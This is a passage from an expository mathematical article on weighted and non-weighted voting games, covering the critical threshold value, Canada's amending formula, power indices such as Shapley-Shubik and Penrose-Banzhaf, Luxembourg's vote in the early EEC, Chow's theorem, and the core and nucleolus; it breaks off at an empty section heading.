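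The definition is only meaningful if the quota is positive. As Freixas and Kurz point out in *On α-roughly weighted games*, if the quota were zero, we could take any game, add a player who can win alone, and give that player all the weight. Every coalition without that player would then weigh zero and could be either winning or losing.

Some games are not even roughly weighted. In the Fano plane game, we can average the weights around the table as before, so that all seven players have the same weight. A line of three players wins and the four players outside it lose, so no positive quota works.

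### The critical threshold value

Gvozdeva, Hemaspaandra and Slinko introduced the critical threshold value, which is the smallest ratio, over all choices of weights, of the heaviest losing coalition's weight to the lightest winning coalition's weight. It is below 1 exactly when the game is weighted, and it is 1 for games that are roughly weighted but not weighted. Some authors also set it to 1 for every weighted game. The game G has the value 4/5, which its weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 give. The Fano plane game has the value 4/3.

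Canada's amending formula cannot be represented by weights, but by this measure it is close to a weighted game. Using the 2021 populations, we can give Ontario weight 5, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta weight 3 each, and the six smaller provinces weight 2 each. The heaviest losing coalitions then weigh 18 and the lightest winning ones weigh 17, so the ratio is 18/17.

No weights do better, because the members of 18 winning coalitions can regroup into only 17 losing ones:

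| Coalitions | Result | Members of each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | win | Ontario and all six smaller provinces |
| 13 | win | Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and four smaller provinces |
| 5 | lose | Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and two smaller provinces |
| 12 | lose | two of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and all six smaller provinces |

Both lists contain Ontario 5 times, the next three provinces 39 times in total and the smaller provinces 82 times. The 17 losing coalitions therefore have the same total weight as the 18 winning ones, so at least one losing coalition weighs at least 18/17 times as much as the lightest winning coalition. This is a trade with lists of unequal length. By the duality theorem for linear programs, every game has such a trade whose ratio of list lengths equals the ratio achieved by the best weights.

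### A ring of winning pairs

Suppose an even number n of players, at least four, sit in a ring, and a coalition wins if it contains two neighbours. We can split the ring into n/2 separate pairs of neighbours, all of which win. We can also split it into two losing coalitions, the players in odd-numbered seats and the players in even-numbered seats. The critical threshold value is therefore at least n/4.

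Equal weights achieve this ratio. If every player has weight 1/2, a winning coalition weighs at least 1. A losing coalition has no two neighbours, so it has at most n/2 members and weighs at most n/4. In a ring of 20 players, a losing coalition can therefore weigh five times as much as a winning one, and no other weights reduce this factor.

The argument works for any game in which no player wins alone and the players can be divided both into winning pairs and into two losing halves. Examples are the earlier game with ten pairs and a legislature with two chambers of equal size, where a bill needs only one vote from each.

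If n is odd, Freixas and Kurz place the players in a row instead of a ring. The value is then (n² − 1)/(4n), which is 6/5 for five players. They conjecture that no game with the same odd number of players has a higher value.

### Why no game exceeds n/4

Freixas and Kurz proved an upper limit of n/3 using two choices of weights. Let k be the size of the largest losing coalition. The first choice gives weight 1 to players who can win alone and 1/2 to everyone else, so losing coalitions weigh at most k/2 and winning ones at least 1. The second gives weight 0 to the members of a largest losing coalition and weight 1 to everyone else. Every winning coalition then contains someone of weight 1, and no losing coalition weighs more than n − k. If k is at most 2n/3, then k/2 is at most n/3, and otherwise n − k is less than n/3.

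They conjectured that the true limit was n/4. A team that included Kurz proved an upper bound of 2n/7. *On Critical Threshold Value for Simple Games* (Pashkovich, 2018) then proved the conjecture in a few lines, using one particular choice of weights, and Hof and colleagues published the proof in full.

We call a list of non-negative weights admissible if every winning coalition weighs at least 1. Let p = (p1, ..., pn) be the admissible list with the smallest sum of squares. Hof and colleagues think of these weights as payments to the players, so p is the admissible payoff vector of minimum norm. In the ring, every payment is 1/2.

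We now need to show that no losing coalition L weighs more than n/4 under these weights. Since L loses, it contains no winning coalition, so every winning coalition includes somebody outside L. Giving weight 1 to everyone outside L and weight 0 to its members therefore produces another admissible list, q1, ..., qn. The weight of L under p is then

p1(1 − q1) + ... + pn(1 − qn) = (p1 + ... + pn) − (p1q1 + ... + pnqn).

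The last bracket cannot be smaller than p1² + ... + pn². To see why, move all the weights a small fraction t of the way from p to q. The new list is still admissible, because every winning coalition weighs at least 1 at both ends. Its sum of squares differs from that of p by

2t × [(p1q1 + ... + pnqn) − (p1² + ... + pn²)] + t² × [(q1 − p1)² + ... + (qn − pn)²].

If the first square bracket were negative, a small enough t would make the whole change negative, since t² shrinks faster than t. But p already has the smallest sum of squares, so the bracket cannot be negative.

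The weight of L is therefore at most

(p1 + ... + pn) − (p1² + ... + pn²) = p1(1 − p1) + ... + pn(1 − pn).

Each of the n terms has the form x(1 − x), which is at most 1/4, so L weighs at most n/4, while every winning coalition weighs at least 1.

Hof and colleagues also describe the games that reach the limit of n/4. If no player can win alone, a game reaches it exactly when some average of winning coalitions gives every player a share of 2/n and some average of losing coalitions gives every player a share of 1/2. The winning coalitions used have two members on average and none has fewer, so all are pairs. For four players the limit is 1, so the three unweighted games on four players are all roughly weighted.

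### When the players can be ranked

Complete games, in which influence ranks all the players, stay closer to weighted games, but their critical threshold value can still grow without limit. For example, suppose a larger firm has 10 partners and 90 associates, and a proposal needs eleven votes, including at least one from a partner. The partners alone lose because they have only ten votes, and the associates alone lose because they have no partner. With weight 9 for each partner and 1 for each associate, both of these losing coalitions weigh 90, while a winning coalition of one partner and ten associates weighs 19. The ratio is 90/19, or about 4.7. No other weights give a smaller ratio, because 90 winning coalitions of one partner and ten associates can be regrouped into 19 losing ones, nine of all the partners and ten of all the associates.

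Freixas and Kurz showed that rules of this kind give values close to √n/2 for large n. They also calculated the highest value for complete games with 9 to 16 players. For 16 players it is 1.875, slightly below √16/2 = 2 and less than half the limit of 4 for simple games in general.

The best general upper limit is √n × (1 + ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. To prove it, Hof and colleagues give each player the weight 1/s, where s is the size of the smallest winning coalition made up of that player and lower-ranked ones. A player who cannot win even with all the lower-ranked players gets weight 1/n.

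A winning coalition with at most √n members weighs at least 1/√n, because its highest-ranked member alone weighs that much. A larger winning coalition does too, because it has more than √n members and each weighs at least 1/n. A losing coalition can have only a few heavy members. If s is the number for some player, the coalition has fewer than s members at that player's rank or above, since otherwise it would win. This restriction limits its total weight to at most 1 + ln n.

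Freixas and Kurz conjectured that a constant times √n is enough, without the logarithm. The conjecture is still open. Because of the logarithm, the known bound is lower than n/4 only for games with more than 1,000 players.

For rules like Canada's, which combine a head count with a weighted test, Freixas and Kurz proved an upper bound of √n. If the head count requires at least √n votes, we give everyone weight 1/√n, so all n players together weigh √n. If it requires fewer, we use the weights from the weighted test, scaled so that its quota is 1, and reduce any weight above 1 to 1. A losing coalition heavier than 1 must have failed the head count, so it has fewer than √n members and weighs less than √n.

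### Computing the value

A linear program finds the critical threshold value quickly when the minimal winning and maximal losing coalitions are both listed. In graph games, the minimal winning coalitions are pairs, so there are few of them to list, but the list of maximal losing coalitions can be extremely long. Hof and colleagues prove that computing the value from the pairs alone is NP-hard.

Finding the size k of the largest losing coalition in a graph game is a standard NP-hard problem. We can build a new game by making two copies of every player and letting two copies win together if they come from the same player or from two players who form a winning pair in the original game. The new game has value k/2, so anyone who could compute this value could also find k.

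The value is at most k/2 because no losing coalition in the new game has more than k members, so none weighs more than k/2 when every player has weight 1/2. It is also at least k/2. The two copies of a player win together, so under any admissible weights at least one of them weighs 1/2 or more. Taking the heavier copy of each member of the largest losing coalition therefore gives a losing coalition that weighs at least k/2.

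The graph is bipartite if the players can be split into two groups so that every winning pair has a member from each. In that case, the heaviest losing coalition and the critical threshold value are both easy to find. For any graph, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the critical threshold value is at most some number fixed in advance.

The critical threshold value has no direct relation to dimension. A legislature that needs one vote from each of two equal chambers has dimension 2 but a critical threshold value of n/4. The eight-player game built from an error-correcting code has dimension 14 but a value of 1, because every coalition of five wins, every coalition of three loses, and the coalitions of four, some winning and some losing, all weigh the same when players have equal weights.

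### Measuring a difference instead of a ratio

In *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, Ezra Einy and Ori Haimanko scale the weights to add up to 1 and subtract the weight of the lightest winning coalition from that of the heaviest losing one. We can define the game's excess as the smallest difference that any weights achieve. It is negative exactly when the game is weighted. For Canada's formula it is 1/26, achieved by the earlier weights, which add up to 26 before scaling.

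If a constant-sum game is not weighted, its critical threshold value is (1 + e)/(1 − e), where e is its excess. The Fano plane game has an excess of 1/7, since equal weights give a line 3/7 of the total and a losing coalition as much as 4/7. Its critical threshold value is therefore (8/7)/(6/7) = 4/3, as before. For other proper games that are not weighted, the critical threshold value lies between 1 + e and (1 + e)/(1 − e).

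When a game is not proper, the excess can be zero even though the critical threshold value is large. An example is the ring with an added player who can win alone. If that player has all the weight, every winning pair in the ring and every losing coalition has weight zero, so the excess is zero. The critical threshold value is still a quarter of the number of players in the ring.

### Large classes of interchangeable players

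For games with no trade of length two, in which any two coalitions are therefore comparable, Einy and Haimanko prove that the excess is small when every class of interchangeable players is large. If there are d classes and the smallest has m members, the excess is at most

(log₂ d + 2)/m.

For example, if a game has four classes of at least 100 members each, some choice of weights ensures that no losing coalition outweighs a winning one by more than 4% of the total weight. This bound does not depend on the total number of players.

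The proof uses profiles, which list how many members a coalition has from each class. Suppose the profiles (4, 1) and (1, 6) both win. Their midpoint is (2.5, 3.5). Rounding both numbers up gives (3, 4), which must also win. Adding a member to each of the original coalitions can make (5, 1) and (1, 7), which still win. Together they have six members of the higher class and eight of the lower one, exactly enough for two coalitions with the profile (3, 4). If that profile lost, the game would have a trade of length two.

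In the same way, the midpoint of two losing profiles, rounded down, always loses. Each rounding changes the count for each class by at most 1/2, but averaging many profiles may take many roundings. A 1999 theorem by Dilworth, Howard and Roberts limits the combined error. It implies that any average of winning profiles lies within (log₂ d + 2)/2 members per class of a profile that wins, and likewise for losing profiles.

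Suppose the excess were as large as the bound. By duality, some average of losing profiles would have at least log₂ d + 2 more members in every class than some average of winning profiles. Replacing each average with a nearby real profile removes at most half of this gap, so some losing coalition would have at least as many members in every class as some winning one, which monotonicity rules out.

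### Two games that test the theorem

The excess can shrink as slowly as 1/m. A game from Einy and Haimanko has m players of weight 20, m of weight 15 and m of weight 12, with m at least 5. A coalition wins if it weighs at least 59, unless it weighs exactly 60. With five players of each weight, this is the dual of the fifteen-player game whose coalitions can be compared in a circle.

A coalition weighs 59 only if its members weigh 20, 15, 12 and 12, and 60 only if it consists of three 20s, four 15s or five 12s. No coalition weighs 58 or 61. Since coalitions of weight 59 win and those of weight 60 lose, two winning coalitions have a combined weight of 118 or at least 121, while two losing ones have a combined weight of 120 or at most 117. These totals never match, so the game has no trade of length two.

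With the given weights, the difference is one unit out of 47m. To check that no weights do better, let a, b and c be the weights of players in the three classes, so that m(a + b + c) = 1. Count the losing coalition of three 20s 16 times, that of four 15s 12 times and that of five 12s 19 times, and take the average:

(16 × 3a + 12 × 4b + 19 × 5c)/47 = (a + b + 2c) + (a + b + c)/47.

The winning coalition weighs a + b + 2c, so one of the losing coalitions outweighs it by at least 1/(47m). The excess tends to zero as the classes grow, but the game is never even roughly weighted.

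The critical threshold value of this game is 60/59 for every m, because any six players win, however many players the game has. The coalitions that determine the value have at most five members, so as m grows, their share of the total weight shrinks along with the difference between them. In the dual game, a coalition needs nearly all the players to win, and the ratio tends to 1.

A ranking of single players is not enough for the theorem, even with large classes. Suppose a committee has 2k senior and 2k junior members, and a proposal needs more than half of the seniors and more than half of all the members. With weight 2 for seniors and 1 for juniors, the lightest winning coalition has k + 1 seniors and k juniors and weighs 3k + 2. All the seniors without any juniors weigh 4k and lose, as do half the seniors with all the juniors, who weigh the same. These losing coalitions outweigh the lightest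 winning one by (k − 2)/(6k) of the total weight. Einy and Haimanko show that no weights reduce this fraction, which approaches 1/6 as the committee grows.

### Coalitions with the wrong label

A third measure, the misclassification measure, is the share of all coalitions that are misclassified when the weights and quota are chosen to make that share as small as possible. A coalition is misclassified if it wins but its weight falls short of the quota, or if it loses but its weight reaches the quota. Albareda-Sambola, Molinero and Roura had introduced a closely related count in 2025.

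For Canada's formula, this share is 3 in 1,024. We can give Ontario weight 7, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta weight 5 each, and the six smaller provinces weight 4 each, with a quota of 31. The only errors are the three coalitions made up of all six smaller provinces and two of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Each has weight 34 but loses because it has less than half the population. No weights can make fewer than three errors, because the game has three trades of length two with no coalition in common, and any weights must mislabel at least one coalition in each trade.

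The weights that minimize the ratio are much worse by this standard. With weights 5, 3 and 2, even the best quota labels 34 coalitions wrongly.

Einy and Haimanko prove that, for games in which any two coalitions are comparable, the share of errors also tends to zero as the classes grow, provided the number of classes stays bounded. With suitable weights, all the errors lie in a narrow band just above the quota. If each player joins a coalition with probability 1/2, the coalition's weight follows roughly a bell curve. This curve widens as the classes grow, while the width of the band stays within a fixed number of individual weights, so the chance that the coalition's weight falls in the band shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√m.

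This guarantee is weak in practice. With three classes, it ensures an error rate below 1% only when each class has about 370,000 members. The actual error rate can be far lower. In the game with weights 20, 15 and 12, a quota of 59 mislabels only the coalitions that weigh exactly 60. With ten players of each weight, that is 582 of more than a billion coalitions.

The three measures can rank games in different orders:

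| Game | Critical threshold value | Excess | Coalitions mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 20, 15 and 12, five players of each | 60/59 | 1/235 | at most 16 in 32,768 |
| Canada's amending formula | 18/17 | 1/26 | 3 in 1,024 |
| Two large chambers of equal size, with a majority needed in each | about 3/2 | about 1/4 | about 1 in 8 with the best head count |
| Ring of 20 players | 5 | 2/5 | at most 1.4% |

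The ring has the highest critical threshold value possible for 20 players, yet only 15,127 of its 1,048,576 coalitions lose. A rule that lets any single player win would classify all the winning coalitions correctly. In the two-chamber legislature, about a quarter of all coalitions win. The best rule that only counts members also accepts about a quarter, but one in four of the coalitions it accepts lacks a majority in one chamber, and it rejects just as many winning coalitions.

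Which measure to use depends on what the weights are for. The share of errors shows how often the result would change if weights replaced a complicated rule. However, it treats all coalitions as equally likely, when in practice some form more often than others. The three errors for Canada, for example, would matter a great deal if the six smaller provinces usually voted together.

The excess is more useful if an institution can keep a written list of exceptions. Adding up a coalition's weights shows whether it wins, unless the total falls within a certain range, where the list is needed. The excess gives the width of that range as a share of all the weight.

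To interpret the critical threshold value, suppose a sponsor pays the players individually and has promised that every winning coalition will receive at least $1 million in total. If the sponsor chooses the payments to minimize the most that any losing coalition receives, that amount is the critical threshold value times $1 million. In the ring of 20 players, some losing coalition receives at least $5 million however the sponsor chooses the payments.

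## Do rules without weights distribute power differently?

Institutions often choose voting weights to give each member a suitable share of influence. A weighted game may serve that purpose even if it mislabels a few coalitions. For example, the family's rule, under which an outing needs both parents or both children, has no weights. All four people have equivalent positions, so any reasonable measure gives each of them a quarter of the influence. Kurz points out that the weighted game [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] also gives each player a quarter.

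### Counting swings

A player has a swing at a losing coalition if joining it would make it win. A power index turns swings into shares of influence.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index is a player's number of swings divided by the total for all players. The Shapley-Shubik index also takes the size of the coalition into account. It is the probability that a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one when all n players join one at a time in random order. For a swing at a coalition of s members, those members must join first, then the player, then the other n − s − 1 players. This happens in s!(n − s − 1)! of the n! possible orders, so the index is the sum of s!(n − s − 1)!/n! over all the player's swings.

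In the family's weighted rule [3; 3, 2, 1, 1], the mother (player 1) can decide alone, and the father (player 2) needs one child's vote.

| Player | Swings at | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅, {2}, {3}, {4}, {3,4} | 5/10 | 7/12 |
| 2 | {3}, {4}, {3,4} | 3/10 | 3/12 |
| 3 | {2} | 1/10 | 1/12 |
| 4 | {2} | 1/10 | 1/12 |

The mother is pivotal in the 6 of the 24 orders where she comes first, and in 2 more for each of her other four swings. Her Shapley-Shubik index is therefore 14/24 = 7/12.

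The Penrose-Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices can disagree widely. In the UN Security Council, a permanent member has 848 swings and a non-permanent member has 84, so the Penrose-Banzhaf index gives each permanent member 16.7% of the power and each non-permanent member 1.7%. The Shapley-Shubik index gives them 19.6% and 0.19%, because permanent members have swings even in coalitions of fourteen, and it counts those swings heavily. The weights can't resolve the disagreement, since a permanent member can have 7, 10 or 1,000 times the weight of a non-permanent one under the same rule.

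### Luxembourg's vote

When the European Economic Community began in 1958, its Council had six members. According to CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A qualified majority was 12 of the 17 votes.

Luxembourg could change the result only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so this could never happen, and Luxembourg had no power despite holding 6% of the votes. Belgium had half as many votes as Germany but nearly two-thirds as much power, 15% against 23.3% by the Shapley-Shubik index.

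*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this textbook example is incomplete. In the Council, 12 votes were enough to pass proposals from the European Commission, but other decisions by weighted voting also needed the support of at least four states. Germany, France and Italy had 12 votes together but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. This second rule is still weighted, with representation [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1], and gives Luxembourg a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/60.

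Luxembourg may also have had influence through its neighbours. If the three Benelux countries had always settled their position by majority and then voted together, each would have had 10% of the power, even under the pure 12-vote rule. Their combined share would have remained 30%, so Luxembourg's gain would have come entirely from Belgium and the Netherlands.

When the Community grew to nine members in 1973, Luxembourg had 2 of the 58 votes, and a proposal needed 41 to pass. Its share of the votes fell to 3.4%, but its Shapley-Shubik index under the pure weighted rule rose from zero to almost 1%. For example, the four largest states had 40 votes together, so Luxembourg's votes could give them enough to pass a proposal.

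### Different rules, same power

Suppose a coalition and its complement both lose, and we change the rule so that both win. Each player belongs to exactly one of the two and gains a swing there, because that coalition would lose without them. They lose a swing at the other coalition, which now wins without them. Not counting the player, the two coalitions have sizes s and n − s − 1. Swings at these sizes count equally in both indices, so nobody's power changes.

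The firm with two partners and four associates, in which a proposal needs three votes including a partner's, can't be represented by weights. The two partners lose on their own, and so do the four associates. If both coalitions won instead, the rule would be [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Under either rule, each partner has 4/15 of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index and each associate has 7/60. The index stays the same because the two coalitions are complementary, so the effects of making both win cancel out for each player. A game and its dual have the same indices for the same reason, since they differ only on complementary pairs that both win or both lose.

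Kurz compared all weighted games with all complete games, in which the players can be ranked by influence. With six players, 60 complete games cannot be represented by weights, but each gives every player the same Shapley-Shubik index as some weighted game, and the same Penrose-Banzhaf index as some weighted game, possibly a different one. With seven or eight players, an exact match is not always possible. The table shows how far a complete game can be from the nearest weighted one, in percentage points.

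| Players | Index | Largest gap for one player | Gaps for all players added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Shapley-Shubik | 1.67 | 6.67 |
| 7 | Penrose-Banzhaf | 1.74 | 6.00 |
| 8 | Shapley-Shubik | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| 8 | Penrose-Banzhaf | 1.39 | 5.67 |

One of the worst cases is a seven-player rule that passes a proposal supported by player 1, by player 2 together with player 3 or 4, or by any four players. It has no weights, because regrouping the players in the winning coalitions {2,3} and {4,5,6,7} can give two losing coalitions, {2,5,6} and {3,4,7}. Player 1 has a Shapley-Shubik index of 50.2% under this rule and 46.9% in the weighted game with the smallest total gap, [84; 38, 27, 19, 16, 9, 9, 3]. In the weighted game, players 2 and 3 each gain half of the difference, and the other four players have the same power as under the original rule.

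Weighted games match the distribution of power more closely for two real rules. Under Canada's amending formula, the Penrose-Banzhaf index is 14.6% for Ontario, 10.6% each for Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, and 8.9% for each smaller province. The weighted game that differs from the formula on only three coalitions gives 13.9%, 10.4% and 9.1%. For the EU Council, Kurz found weighted games that match either index to within 0.00001, although representing the rule exactly takes eight weighted games if we combine them only with "and".

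Kurz concludes that using non-weighted complete games is probably not worthwhile if only the distribution of power matters. The calculations suggest that the worst gap may shrink as the number of players grows, but nobody has proved this. For nine to eleven players, Kurz has only lower bounds on the worst gap.

### Shares that weights cannot provide

Simple games whose players cannot all be ranked allow more distributions of power. Suppose a committee wants one member to have half as much power as each of the others. Giving that member weight 1 and everyone else weight 2 never achieves this, because the member is null, like Luxembourg, if the quota is even, and interchangeable with the others if it is odd.

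Kurz reports that for 6 to 18 players, some simple game achieves this target exactly under the Shapley-Shubik index. The best weighted games seem to miss it by an amount proportional to 1/n. Both this error and the share the member should receive, 1/(2n − 1), shrink as the committee grows, so the error remains large relative to that share.

The inverse power problem is to find a game that gives a desired distribution of power. Alon and Edelman, in *The inverse Banzhaf problem* (2010), describe how some New York counties approach it. Each town has one representative, and the county chooses the representatives' weights so that their Penrose-Banzhaf indices are close to the towns' shares of the population. The county recalculates the weights after every census. A federal court found this system unconstitutional in Nassau County in 1993, but the ruling did not bind counties outside the court's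 district.

Some target distributions of power cannot be achieved even if the rule does not have to use weights. A simple game with two players can only give all the power to one of them or half to each. Alon and Edelman prove that adding many other players with negligible power does not make it possible to give the two players 75% and 25%.

To see why, fix the votes of the two main players. If some coalitions of the other players then win and some lose, a theorem about the edges of a cube implies that the other players have at least as many swings as there are coalitions with the rarer result. These players have little power and therefore few swings, so the rarer result must occur in very few coalitions. We can switch those coalitions to the more common result, and each switch changes a player's number of swings by at most one. Only the two main players matter in the resulting game, and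 their shares have hardly changed.

In general, suppose all but k players together have at most a share ε of the power, with ε below 1/(k + 1). Then some game in which those players are null has a distribution that differs by at most

(2k + 1)ε/(1 − (k + 1)ε) + ε

when we add up the gaps for all players. For k = 2 and ε = 1%, this is just over 6 percentage points.

The theorem implies that in every simple game, the players' shares of power differ from the target of 75% and 25% by at least 11 percentage points in total. If the other players have 5.5% or more, their excess and the matching shortfall of the main two add up to at least 11 points. If they have less, the distribution is within 38.5 points of that of some two-player game. Every two-player game is at least 50 points from the target, so the total difference is at least 11.5 points.

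Letting each town send several representatives who vote independently removes this obstacle. If one town sends three representatives and another sends one, all with equal votes, the towns have exactly 75% and 25% of the power. Alon and Edelman show that large enough delegations can approximate any distribution of power among regions.

### Counts that identify a weighted game

Any simple game with n players has a total number of winning coalitions and, for each player, a number of winning coalitions that contain that player. In 1961 Chao-Kong Chow proved that these n + 1 numbers completely identify a weighted game. In *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*, De, Diakonikolas and colleagues state the theorem for threshold functions, where it says that no other Boolean function has all the same counts as a given threshold function.

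Trades give a short proof that a weighted game is the only simple game with its counts. Suppose a second simple game has the same number of winning coalitions as the weighted game, and the same number containing each player. Then equally many coalitions win only in the weighted game as win only in the second game, and each player appears equally often in both groups. If the groups were not empty, they would form a trade in the weighted game, but weighted games have no trades. The two games are therefore the same.

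*The counting vector of a simple game* shows that the n counts for individual players distinguish any two weighted games, even without the total. Each count is a whole number from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ weighted games with n named players.

Games without weights can share all n + 1 counts. If the family's winning pairs were {Ann, Cathrin} and {Bob, Dave} instead of the parents and the children, there would still be seven winning coalitions, and each person would still belong to five. These two rules differ only in the players' names, but *The counting vector of a simple game* also gives a pair that differ in structure. In both, seven players vote, and any four of them win. Seven coalitions of three also win:

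- in one game, {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {1,3,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {3,4,6} and {4,5,7}
- in the other, the same list with {1,2,5} and {2,3,4} in place of {1,2,4} and {2,3,5}

Every player belongs to three of the seven coalitions in each list. Any two coalitions in the first list share a player, but in the second game the disjoint coalitions {2,3,4} and {1,5,6} both win.

In *Regular Simple Games*, Einy and Lehrer (1989) determine exactly which games the counts identify, and call these games regular. Every weighted game is regular, and so are some games without weights. A trade that uses the same coalition twice does not directly produce a second game with the same counts, because a coalition can appear only once in a game's list of winning coalitions.

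Einy and Lehrer also relate the counts to swings. If we remove a player from every winning coalition that contains them, the coalitions that then lose are the player's swings. The ones that still win are all the winning coalitions without that player. Therefore

winning coalitions with the player = (the player's swings + all winning coalitions)/2.

The number of swings each player has is not enough to identify a game. Every player has three swings in the family's rule, in [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] and in [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], but these games have 7, 11 and 5 winning coalitions respectively.

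### Games that no index can tell apart

The Shapley-Shubik index and the version of the Penrose-Banzhaf index that divides a player's swings by 2ⁿ⁻¹ are both semivalues. A semivalue gives each swing a weight that depends only on the size of the coalition. To calculate any semivalue, we need only a table of how many swings each player has at each coalition size. If two games have the same table, every semivalue assigns each player the same power in both games.

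Fried calculated the table for all 7,579 simple games with five named players. Of these games, 5,055 have a table that no other game shares, and the other 2,524 fall into 907 groups of games with the same table. All 3,285 weighted games are among the 5,055.

In one pair, these are the minimal winning coalitions:

| Game | Minimal winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| First | {1,4,5}, {3,4,5}, {2,4,5}, {1,2,3} |
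| Second | {1,4,5}, {3,4,5}, {2,3,5}, {1,2,4} |

In both games, players 1, 2 and 3 each have two swings in coalitions of two and two in coalitions of three, while players 4 and 5 each have three in coalitions of each size. Both indices therefore give players 1, 2 and 3 a sixth of the power each, and players 4 and 5 a quarter each. But players 4 and 5 can block a proposal together only in the second game. In the first, the other three players can win without them.

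Fried conjectures that a weighted game never has the same table as any other simple game, and suggests searching for counterexamples with more players. The conjecture follows from Chow's theorem and an identity in Fried's paper, so no search is necessary.

Let B(k) be the number of winning coalitions with k members. We can choose one of them and then one of its members in k × B(k) ways. If we remove that member, the remaining k − 1 players either lose, which is a swing, or win. Each winning coalition of k − 1 players appears n − k + 1 times, once for each outsider who could have been the removed member. So

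all players' swings at coalitions of size k − 1 = k × B(k) − (n − k + 1) × B(k − 1).

Since B(0) = 0, we can use the table to calculate B(1) through B(n) in order. For the pair above, no coalition of one or two players wins. The 12 swings at coalitions of two give 12 = 3 × B(3), so B(3) = 4. The 12 swings at coalitions of three give 12 = 4 × B(4) − 2 × 4, so B(4) = 5. Including the full set, there are 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 winning coalitions.

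The table therefore determines the total number of winning coalitions and each player's swings. Einy and Lehrer's formula converts these into Chow's counts. In the example, players 1, 2 and 3 each belong to (4 + 10)/2 = 7 winning coalitions, and players 4 and 5 each belong to (6 + 10)/2 = 8. If a weighted game had the same table as another simple game, the two games would have the same counts, so by Chow's theorem they would be the same game.

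### The difficulty of calculating power

For a weighted game with small whole-number weights, we can count a player's swings without listing coalitions. We multiply the factors (1 + xʷ) for all the other players, where w is each player's weight. The coefficient of xᵗ is the number of coalitions of those players with total weight t. For Luxembourg in 1958, the product is (1 + x⁴)³(1 + x²)². Luxembourg has a swing only when the other members of a coalition have total weight 11, and the product has no x¹¹ term, so it has no swings. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) uses formal power series, a related tool, to calculate both indices.

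When the weights have many digits, this product can have far too many terms. Prasad and Kelly proved that computing the Penrose-Banzhaf index, with swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, is #P-complete, so as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. However, *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) notes that sampling coalitions at random gives accurate estimates efficiently.

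The same paper reports that reconstructing a weighted game exactly from Chow's counts or from its Shapley-Shubik indices is computationally intractable. Approximate reconstruction is possible, and O'Donnell and Servedio gave an efficient randomized method in *The Chow Parameters Problem*, almost half a century after Chow's theorem. *On the Complexity of the Inverse Semivalue Problem for Weighted Voting Games* (2018) notes that Chow's counts are essentially equivalent to the unscaled numbers of swings, so the inverse power problem for those numbers is the same as reconstructing a game from Chow's counts.

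The effect of members leaving can be even harder to predict. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) gives the example [8; 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3]. A player of weight 2 has a swing in 8 of the 32 coalitions of the other players, so its probability of a swing is 1/4. If the quota stays the same, this probability falls to 3/16 when a player of weight 3 leaves, but remains 1/4 when another player of weight 2 leaves.

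Kaczmarek and Rothe ask whether deleting at most k other players can reduce a chosen player's index. They prove this problem is NP^PP-complete, as are the versions in which the index must stay the same or not rise. Even if we could instantly compare numbers of swings, we would still have to search through the possible sets of players to delete. The proof uses very large weights, so it does not rule out quick answers for a council with a few dozen members and small weights.

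## Do weights settle how the winners divide the prize?

Power indices measure how often a player can change the result. They do not determine how the members of a winning coalition would share what they win, such as a budget or the ministries in a new government. Suppose the prize is one unit, and a division x gives each player i a share xᵢ of at least 0, with the shares adding up to 1. We write x(S) for the total that the members of a coalition S receive.

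### Divisions that no coalition can block

A winning coalition can take the whole unit, so it can block any division that gives its members less. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block, which are those with x(S) = 1 for every winning coalition S.

A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player. If player i has a veto, giving i the whole unit is a division in the core, because every winning coalition contains i and so receives 1. Conversely, take any division in the core and any player i with a positive share. The other players together receive less than 1, so they form a losing coalition. By monotonicity, every coalition without i loses, so i has a veto. The same argument shows that the core consists of all divisions that share the unit among veto players only.

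Whether the game has weights makes no difference here, as all four combinations occur:

| | Veto player, so the core is non-empty | No veto player, so the core is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | UN Security Council | simple majority among three players |
| Not weighted | two-station network with an extra link in front | the family's rule |

*Links Are Not Enough* (2026) applies the theorem to countries negotiating a joint agreement. If the target is modest, no country is indispensable, so however the gains are divided, some coalition can block the division.

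### The least core and the nucleolus

When the core is empty, we can still look for the divisions that give coalitions the least reason to object. The shortfall of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the amount it could secure minus the amount it receives. Game theorists call this the coalition's excess, but it differs from the excess of a game, which compares losing coalitions with winning ones.

The least core is the set of divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, gives the linear program: minimize e, subject to

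x(S) + e ≥ 1 for every winning coalition S, x1 + ... + xn = 1, and every xi ≥ 0.

In other words, a division in the least core gives the worst-paid winning coalition as much as possible.

Several divisions may do this equally well, and the nucleolus is one of them. For each division, we list the shortfalls of all 2ⁿ coalitions from largest to smallest. The nucleolus is the division whose list has the smallest first entry and, among those that tie, the smallest second entry, and so on. David Schmeidler introduced it in the 1960s and proved that exactly one division meets this condition. The definition requires that at most one player can win alone, since two such players would each be entitled to the whole unit.

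The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core is nonempty, and it gives interchangeable players equal shares, so it divides the unit equally among the veto players. In the Security Council, each permanent member receives 1/5 and the other ten members receive nothing, whereas the Shapley-Shubik index gives each of those ten 0.19%.

### The more-than-half test

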